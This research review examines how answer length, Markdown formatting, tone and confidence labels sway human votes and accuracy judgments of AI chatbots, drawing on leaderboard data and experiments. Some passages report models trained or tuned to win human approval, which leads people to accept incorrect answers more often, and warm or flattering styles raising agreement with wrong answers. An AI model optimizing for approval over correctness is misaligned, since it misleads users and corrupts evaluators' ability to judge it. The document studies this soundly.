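Here β_A and β_B are the strength scores of models A and B. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Analysts choose the scores that best fit all the votes.

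Style control adds a term for how the two answers look:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

The list z contains the differences between A's answer and B's, such as how much longer A's is or how much more bold text it has, each in standard deviations. The list γ contains a coefficient for each feature, which analysts estimate from the votes at the same time as the strength scores. The product γ·z is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its coefficient. Analysts then rank the models by β alone, which estimates how each would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

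Researchers often report a coefficient γ as a change in the odds of winning, which are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. An advantage of one standard deviation on a feature multiplies the odds by e^γ. Suppose an answer with one standard deviation more bold text has 19% higher odds, so γ is about 0.17. If the two models are otherwise evenly matched, the odds go from 1 to 1.19, and the chance of winning goes from 50% to 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54%. If A already had an 80% chance, its odds would go from 4 to 4.76 and its chance to about 83%.

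### Length and tone on LMArena

LMSYS, the team behind the site, published an early version of this analysis, *Does style matter?*, in August 2024. It covered the length of each answer and its use of Markdown, a simple way of marking up headings, bold text and lists. The researchers measured length in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. They divided each difference between two answers by the answers' total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

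The table converts their coefficients into changes in win odds per standard deviation.

| Features in the analysis | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | +28.3% | +3.1% | +2.4% | +1.9% |
| Formatting only | – | +11.7% | +4.5% | +5.8% |
| Length only | +30.6% | – | – | – |

Length mattered most, and LMSYS called the effects of Markdown "second order". Lists seemed to matter nearly four times as much when the analysis left out length, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

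All of those models are old, but the pattern lasted at least a year. In July 2025, the site released 140,000 more conversations, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis, using a language model to classify each set of answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't adjust for which models wrote them. In the full analysis, the largest coefficient for tone was −0.04, for negative answers, compared with 0.24 for length. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero.

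The tone labels also partly reflect an answer's content. LMArena's example of a "very negative" answer correctly denies that Egypt was ever transported across the Golden Gate Bridge and curtly calls the question nonsense. The correctness of such answers may help explain why very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time.

Controlling for tone and style lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Developers evidently adapt models to what voters like.

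Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the unadjusted version became the default for search in August 2025 because style seemed to have different effects there, which suggests the adjusted version was the default elsewhere. In May 2026, the site added two more corrections of the same mathematical kind, after finding that a new way of collecting votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

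The value of formatting also seems to depend on the request. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used LMArena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how preferences vary across prompts. Bold text, tables and structured lists helped most when people were looking for information or practical guidance. For such requests, many voters can't easily check the answer, but a clear list is also useful. Voters also tended to favour models that scored well on standard tests of ability, so their choices did not depend on style alone.

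### Long answers and plain text on Showdown

Showdown is a leaderboard that the AI data company Scale AI built into a chat application. During ordinary conversations, the application invites people to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from a rival model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the raw results by length. Answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. The remaining 13% were presumably ties, since users could also call both answers good or both bad.

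These raw figures may partly reflect which models write long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did, and it ranked first before any adjustment. Controlling for length moved it down to fourth.

In the style-controlled analysis, people preferred longer answers and richer formatting. They also seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the analysis could explain the pattern. Few people enjoy waiting, so a positive coefficient does not necessarily show that people like the feature itself.

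Two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text without Markdown, and they ranked 9th and 12th out of 13. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 up to 5th. It also raised o4-mini's score, but not its rank. When the researchers also controlled for length and loading time, o3 returned to 9th. Plain text may well have lost these models votes, but the estimated size of the effect depends on which other factors the analysis includes.

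### French votes on Compar:IA

The most detailed analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines 137,113 votes on French-language conversations with 116 models, leaving out ties. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the analysis measures only the text the user had seen before voting.

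The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with one standard deviation more of each feature. All the figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers. The last column comes from a joint analysis that also includes length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
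| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Bold text had the strongest association of any formatting feature. Its 95% confidence interval was 16.0% to 22.4% when the analysis covered formatting alone and 8.8% to 13.6% in the joint analysis. The joint analysis used only the 127,092 votes with every measurement, but that does not explain the drop, because analyzing formatting alone on those same votes gave a figure of 20.4% for bold.

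When lists are analyzed alone, they are associated with 17% higher odds of winning. Once length and the language measures are included, the association is close to zero and not statistically significant. Lists may have no effect by themselves, or voters may like long answers that combine headings, bold phrases and lists. These features usually appear together, so their effects can't be separated with these data.

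Bold text seems to matter more here than on LMArena, and length less, but the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Although a longer answer had only 8.3% higher odds of winning in the joint analysis, length had the largest coefficient, as on LMArena, when Zilinskas and colleagues added it to the formatting features. Its coefficient shrank only after they added the language measures, which overlap with length. They also measured differences in absolute terms, so 100 extra tokens counted the same whether the rival answer had 100 tokens or 2,000.

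Extra length also seems to help less as answers get longer. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds, and among longer ones with 6.3% higher odds. One would expect this if people want enough detail to answer the question and have little use for more.

### Readability and varied vocabulary

The readability of the wording measures ease of reading more directly than headings or bold text do, but it barely predicted the votes. The researchers used three readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. The only formula designed for French showed almost no association with the votes (−0.8%).

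Varied vocabulary was a much better predictor. The researchers measured it as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's total length. An answer one standard deviation higher on this measure had 16.8% higher odds of winning. Varied vocabulary presumably makes a text harder to read, if anything, but it may also mean that the answer is more specific.

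So these votes give little support to the idea that people simply choose whichever answer is easier to read. But readability formulas can't distinguish a clear explanation from a muddled one that uses equally short words, and two of the three were designed for English. The three also overlap, so each one's contribution is hard to estimate.

### Weaker effects in longer conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single request and the rest after a longer conversation. Bold text was much less strongly linked to winning in the longer conversations. In the analysis of formatting alone, which here limited the influence of extreme cases, bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one request and 7.4% higher odds after several. In the joint analysis, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The associations for length and varied vocabulary were only slightly weaker in longer conversations,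 and neither difference was statistically significant.

Theories of persuasion would predict this if bold text works as a peripheral cue. After several exchanges, users have seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so they have less need to judge by appearance.

However, people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different requests or read more carefully from the start. Some of the difference could also come from how the researchers counted bold phrases. They added them up across all the answers in a conversation, so the same total difference would be less noticeable when spread over several answers. But they counted length the same way, and its association fell much less, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

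The direction of the result depended less on the type of request. Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects the researchers examined, from education (+15.0%) to politics and government (+63.7%). Among types of task, the only exception was translation (−11.8%, not significant), where emphasis has no obvious use. But the researchers sorted the tasks with keyword rules that nobody had checked against these conversations, so the differences between tasks are only suggestive.

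### Whether adjusted rankings are better

In the joint analysis, 36 of the 116 models moved ten or more places. The model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

On 27 July 2026, turning on style control on the public leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. This looks like a correction to anyone who already believes GPT-5.3 is the better model, but that belief comes from other evidence, so it can't show that style control works in general.

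Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on voters' preferences. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and covered 38 of the models. Its correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.64 after adjustment for everything in the joint analysis.

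Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it with six of them. None of the changes was statistically significant. For the broad index, the interval for the formatting adjustment runs from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.05, so a small improvement remains possible. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest on the public leaderboard.

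These tests are an imperfect standard because several cover mathematics, science or programming, whereas a third of the French votes concerned requests for an explanation. A ranking could become a better measure of how well models explain things without matching the results of a mathematics test more closely. Still, there is no evidence here that the adjusted rankings track capability better than the original ones.

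### Longer answers seem more factual

Votes show which answer people preferred but not what they thought was good about it. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants typed a request, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they also rated the answer they had liked best on seven qualities, including whether it was "factual and informative" and whether it was helpful.

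Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. Among answers to the same request, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, and those with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher. The researchers adjusted both figures for differences between models and for the other features they measured.

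The researchers then compared the best-liked answer with the others. When it was longer, people rated it as more factual and informative. When it had more lists and headings, they rated it as more helpful and creative. These associations were small. An extra standard deviation of length went with an increase of only 0.09 standard deviations in the rating for being factual and informative.

The ratings don't establish that people mistake length for accuracy. A single question covered both being factual and being informative, and a longer answer can easily be more informative. Half the answers were no more than 57 words long, so extra words may often have added something useful. The analysis didn't include a check on whether the longer answers were more accurate. People might also have rated an answer highly on everything because they liked it.

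Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low because the search missed many indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. This suggests that some of the apparent bias towards long answers is a preference people would openly defend, rather than the effect of a cue they are unaware of.

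Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and an answer that was one standard deviation longer still scored 1.84 points higher. Differences between strong and weak models can't explain that result, but the longer answer may also be more complete.

### Why votes cannot separate style from substance

Formatted answers tend to be more complete, because an answer that covers more of a question is usually longer, and longer answers have more need of headings and bold phrases. If voters want completeness, formatted answers will win more often even if nobody cares about the formatting.

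Suppose that voters ignore bold text altogether and choose the more complete answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that the answer with more bold text is the more complete one in 60% of comparisons. It will then win this share of the votes:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54

That is about the same as the 54% in the earlier example, where one standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds. The Compar:IA result could therefore arise even if bold text changed no votes.

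The strength scores in the Bradley–Terry model solve only part of this problem. They account for some models writing better answers in general. In the French data, including them reduced the association for bold text from 29.1% to 11.0%. But each model has a single score, and a model may give a full answer to one request and a thin answer to the next. If it also uses more bold text in the full answer, the formula attributes votes to the bold text that were due to the content.

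Style control can penalise a model for giving better answers. LMSYS acknowledged this risk in 2024 with the example of a model that works through a problem step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. If voters choose the answer for its reasoning, style control attributes some of those wins to length and lowers the model's strength score.

The adjustment can also leave some of the influence of style in place, because it covers only the features that were measured. If the analysis measured only length and formatting, for example, a confident tone would still raise a model's strength score. In Caoui's analysis, voters strongly disliked answers that sounded tentative.

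Formatting may also be part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, highlighting and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. It is not a mistake to vote for a well-organised answer because it is easier to use. Whether a leaderboard should adjust for formatting depends on what it is meant to measure, so the researchers recommend publishing rankings with and without the adjustment side by side.

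In these analyses, an answer's length and layout help predict whether it will win. A developer who trains a model on such votes is therefore likely to get longer and more heavily formatted answers, whether voters were responding to the layout or to the content that came with it. None of the analyses checked whether the answers were correct, so they can't show whether tidy formatting leads people to accept errors. Testing that requires experiments that hold the content fixed.

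## Experiments that separate the presentation of AI answers from their accuracy

To test whether tidy formatting makes people believe AI answers, researchers need answers whose correctness they already know. They would prepare a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, with one version of each in plain paragraphs and another with headings, bold text and lists. Each rater would see one of the four versions at random and rate its accuracy and overall quality separately.

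The table shows three invented sets of accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented result | Plain: correct | Plain: incorrect | Formatted: correct | Formatted: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bonus for all answers | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Loss of ability to tell right from wrong | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Errors become easier to spot | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

In the first row, formatting raises every answer's rating by half a point, and raters place correct answers a full point above incorrect ones. In the second row, formatted answers also score half a point higher on average, but the gap between correct and incorrect answers shrinks to 0.2. Researchers who compared only the averages could not distinguish these two results. In the third row, formatting helps raters find mistakes, as typed text seems to do for spelling errors in essays.

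Formatting can do harm even when it raises the ratings of correct and incorrect answers by the same amount. If only the incorrect answer is formatted, its rating is 0.5 points below that of the plain correct answer, instead of 1.0. Someone who acts on any answer they rate above 4.2 would act on the incorrect answer only if it were formatted.

A change in the gap is much harder to detect than a bonus of the same size. The bonus is the difference between two averages, each from half of the raters. A change in the gap is a difference between two differences, so it depends on four averages, each from a quarter of the raters. This doubles the margin of error, which means researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. If each person rates one answer, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would require about 1,400 people for a bonus and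 about 5,600 for a change in the gap.

### Answers with deliberate errors

Early evidence suggested that people often miss errors in well-written AI answers. In 2024, Samia Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Participants in their small user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. But the researchers used the answers as ChatGPT had written them, so they could not tell whether people would have noticed the same errors in plainer prose.

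Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately introduced errors into AI answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways and edited the results by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some contained minor errors such as invented names, and some contained major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Others had their facts right but included the spelling or grammatical mistakes of an English learner. Each type had versions of about 100 and 50 words.

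The judges compared answers in pairs. They included 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, as well as 20 "experts" and two language models. The experts all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji did not choose them for their knowledge of the subjects.

The table shows each group's overall Elo ratings for four of the versions. Ratings start at 1,000, and an answer rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

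| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

By these ratings, crowd workers would favour a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, while experts would favour the short correct answer about 69% of the time. GPT-4 also rated the short correct answers higher, but it rated answers with major errors above correct ones with poor grammar.

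The crowd workers may not have believed the errors. They had to choose the better answer, and some may have wanted more detail. Wu and Aji therefore ran a second round with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowd workers gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct ones 963, which is nearly the same. Experts gave the same two kinds of answer 787 and 1040.

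Length affected the accuracy ratings too. Crowd workers rated long correct answers 93 points above short correct ones, and experts rated them 140 points higher. Some judges may have counted completeness as part of accuracy. The expert ratings are also imprecise, since experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons in the first round, and a rating based on so few comparisons could easily be off by 100 points.

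This study included known errors and asked a separate question about accuracy, two important parts of the ideal design. But it did not vary formatting, and halving an answer's length removes content as well as words.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

Errors may also be harder to notice in an answer that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

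The crowd workers found fewer errors than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers written without instructions about tone and 22 for assertive ones. Because the models wrote new text each time, the answers also differed in content, and the cautious ones tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Comparing the workers with the researchers partly corrects for these differences, but the researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

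The same study shows that a general impression can bias judgments of accuracy. To check attention, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. These workers were not giving overall scores, so having different people rate accuracy and quality doesn't fully prevent this bias.

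Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation. In their second experiment, 179 people saw language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some with a short one (24 to 34 words) and some with none. The wording also expressed high, medium or low confidence. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

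Longer explanations and more confident wording both made people surer that the answer was right. To measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often people gave a higher probability of being right to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.50. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if the two conditions did not differ than if they did.

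The result resembles the equal bonus in the invented table, but participants were already close to guessing, so they had little ability to lose. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. An explanation is also more than presentation, because a good argument is a reason to believe an answer, although these participants apparently couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

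These errors matter more if developers use people's ratings to train models. Hosking and colleagues found that more assertive answers tended to receive higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). A version of Llama 2 trained on large amounts of human preference data also sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same rated quality, though comparing two models can't establish that the training caused the difference.

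Later in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such training directly. After training with human feedback, a model won more approval from people who had limited time to check its answers, but its answers were not correct more often. People accepted its incorrect answers more often than before the training, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming tasks. The training could change the arguments and the code as well as the style, so the study does not show that presentation made the errors harder to spot.

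### Warm chatbots

Two studies from 2026 randomly varied both whether a chatbot's answer was correct and how the chatbot presented it. In the first, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. One group had a neutral chatbot, while the other got the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web before answering.

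Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9 times, *p* = 0.03). It also raised the odds of agreeing with a correct answer by a factor of about 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8, *p* = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that a warm style makes people rely on incorrect answers, but the two estimates are practically the same, even though only the first is statistically significant.

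If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot, and equally so whether it is right or wrong. This is uncertain, because the effect on agreement was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (*p* = 0.077), and warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right.

One strength of the study is that it recorded people's final answers, which are closer to what they believed than a rating of the chatbot would be. Participants' use of ordinary websites varied widely, with 82 visiting them for all six questions and 63 for none. The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, which is a sensible way to screen out careless answers but may have removed some of the people who relied on the chatbot most.

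### Labels for confidence and sources

The second study tested factuality indicators, features meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The incorrect answers multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, gave the drug's starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg, or recommended watering the plant every day.

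Some answers had no indicator. Others had a label, percentage or speech bubble showing high or low confidence, icons for sources, or sources with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers assigned these at random, so a high-confidence label was as likely to appear on an incorrect answer as on a correct one.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63. Among those who saw an expression of confidence, answers with high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers with low confidence 3.62. Expressed confidence, though uninformative, therefore affected accuracy ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, they trusted correct answers far more than incorrect ones (*d* = 1.94), so they evidently cared about accuracy but had trouble detecting it.

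Warren and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between correct and incorrect answers when the confidence level changed. But the gap was only about 0.15 points, and even with about 4,100 people in that analysis, only a change of about 0.11 points would have been significant. A high-confidence label could have halved people's small ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones without producing a significant result. The results may also depend on the particular errors, because the study used only three pairs of answers.

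Still, this study comes closest to the ideal design. It varied correctness and a feature of the display independently, and measured perceived accuracy separately from trust and overall impression. However, it did not vary the formatting of the answer itself.

Readers can reasonably use a good confidence label as evidence about an answer's accuracy, but its meaning can be unclear. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work.

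Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. They kept only the ratings in which the two already matched, such as when doubtful wording accompanied a low probability. In those ratings, people were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. Style can therefore help readers if it varies with accuracy, but bold text and bullet points normally do not.

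### The same answer with more structure

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came closest to isolating formatting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to increase one feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to reduce that feature again, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment was used.

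The researchers compared these choices with those of reward models, which predict what people will prefer and are used to train language models. The table shows how often each preferred the version with more of a feature.

| Feature increased | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People strongly favoured lists but usually rejected padding. On the public leaderboards, where extra length usually brings extra content, longer answers tend to win.

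The 90% figure shows that people agree in preferring lists, but the preference may be slight, because even a slight preference can decide the choice when two answers contain the same information. In a sample of the reward models' training data, where the answers also differed in content, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

The rewriting may have changed more than the structure, since "improved mood" became "mood elevation" in the example about exercise. The paper's appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check exactly how GPT-4o produced the less structured versions. More importantly, the researchers asked people which answer they preferred. Someone could choose the list because it was easier to read and still think both answers equally likely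 to be true.

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied how fast AI-written text appeared on the screen and found that the text's quality was rated highest at a medium speed, about 600 words per minute. The speed can't have improved the writing, but the ratings were of quality, not accuracy. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 reversed its choice between two answers after bold text or lists were added to the one it had rejected. These examples show that formatting can change a model's judgment, but they don't show how people respond.

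Studies of belief have often held formatting constant or used only correct answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) edited incorrect answers to match the format and level of detail of correct ones, so that participants could not spot the errors from superficial cues. This is good practice for testing other aids to judgment, but it meant the study could not test the effect of formatting. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI answers, but in its fact-checking task the AI was always right.

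No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only bullets, bold text or headings and asked people how accurate the answers were, so it is still unclear whether formatting alone makes people believe incorrect AI answers. The results for length, tone and labels make an effect plausible, but those features also convey content or imply something about the answer's reliability. In earlier research on statements, print contrast changed ratings of beauty far more than ratings of truth, which suggests that formatting would affect belief less than preference.

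### When a preference for formatting is a mistake

Someone following a recipe can keep their place more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph. A nurse can find a dose faster if it is in bold. Both have good reason to prefer the formatted answer. But if the nurse also thinks the dose is more likely to be correct because it is in bold, that is a mistake, because bold type adds no evidence for the dose.

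Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favouring several features of answers. For jargon and vagueness, retraining brought the models closer to people's choices. For lists, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs, although the increase was not significant. Before retraining, the models had favoured lists about as much as people did, so there was little excess to remove.

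Ease of use makes an answer better only if its content is sound. Clear steps for taking the wrong dose are more dangerous than a muddled paragraph that sends the reader to a pharmacist. A rater can therefore be right that a formatted incorrect answer is easy to follow, but wrong to give it a high overall rating.

Formatting can also improve judgments of accuracy rather than bias them. A list may separate claims that a paragraph runs together, making each one easier to check. If ratings then rise for correct answers and fall for incorrect ones, as in the third row of the invented table, formatting has helped people judge accuracy. Researchers can detect this only if they include both correct and incorrect answers.

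### Rating questions that separate use from belief

If researchers ask raters "Which answer is better?", the responses mix how easy an answer is to use with how much raters believe it. Asking "How accurate is this answer?" is an improvement, but raters may take accuracy to include completeness, as they may have done in Wu and Aji's study. It would be more precise to ask about a specific claim, such as "What is the probability that the starting dose in this answer is correct?" Researchers can then compare the estimates with whether the dose is correct.

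Researchers could measure ease of use by asking people how easy it was to find the dose, or by timing them as they look for it. The two sets of ratings need not agree. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had paraphrased, especially for clarity, but they were divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly trusting the human originals more and others strongly favouring the paraphrases.

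It also helps to ask participants what they would do. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to the next. Readers rated the rewritten versions as more credible than the originals, but their intentions to act did not change to match. Because the models had rewritten the texts, the experiment didn't test presentation alone. The result still suggests that a higher credibility rating may overstate how much a text changes behaviour. Asking "Would you follow this advice without checking it?" would come closer to measuring the harm that matters.

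Careful wording won't be enough if raters can't identify errors, so researchers should also test people who know the subject, or give some raters a reliable source to consult. If formatting affects only the estimates of raters without the source, they probably relied on formatting because they had no better way to judge the answers.

Researchers could also show people the same answer in both formats side by side and ask which version is more likely to be correct, with "equally likely" as an option. Because the claims are identical, choosing either version would be a mistake, which would not be true if the question were which version people would rather use. But the comparison would make the purpose of the study obvious, and people who notice that the content is the same may correct for a bias that would affect them if they saw only one version. The main test should therefore show each person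 a single version of each answer.
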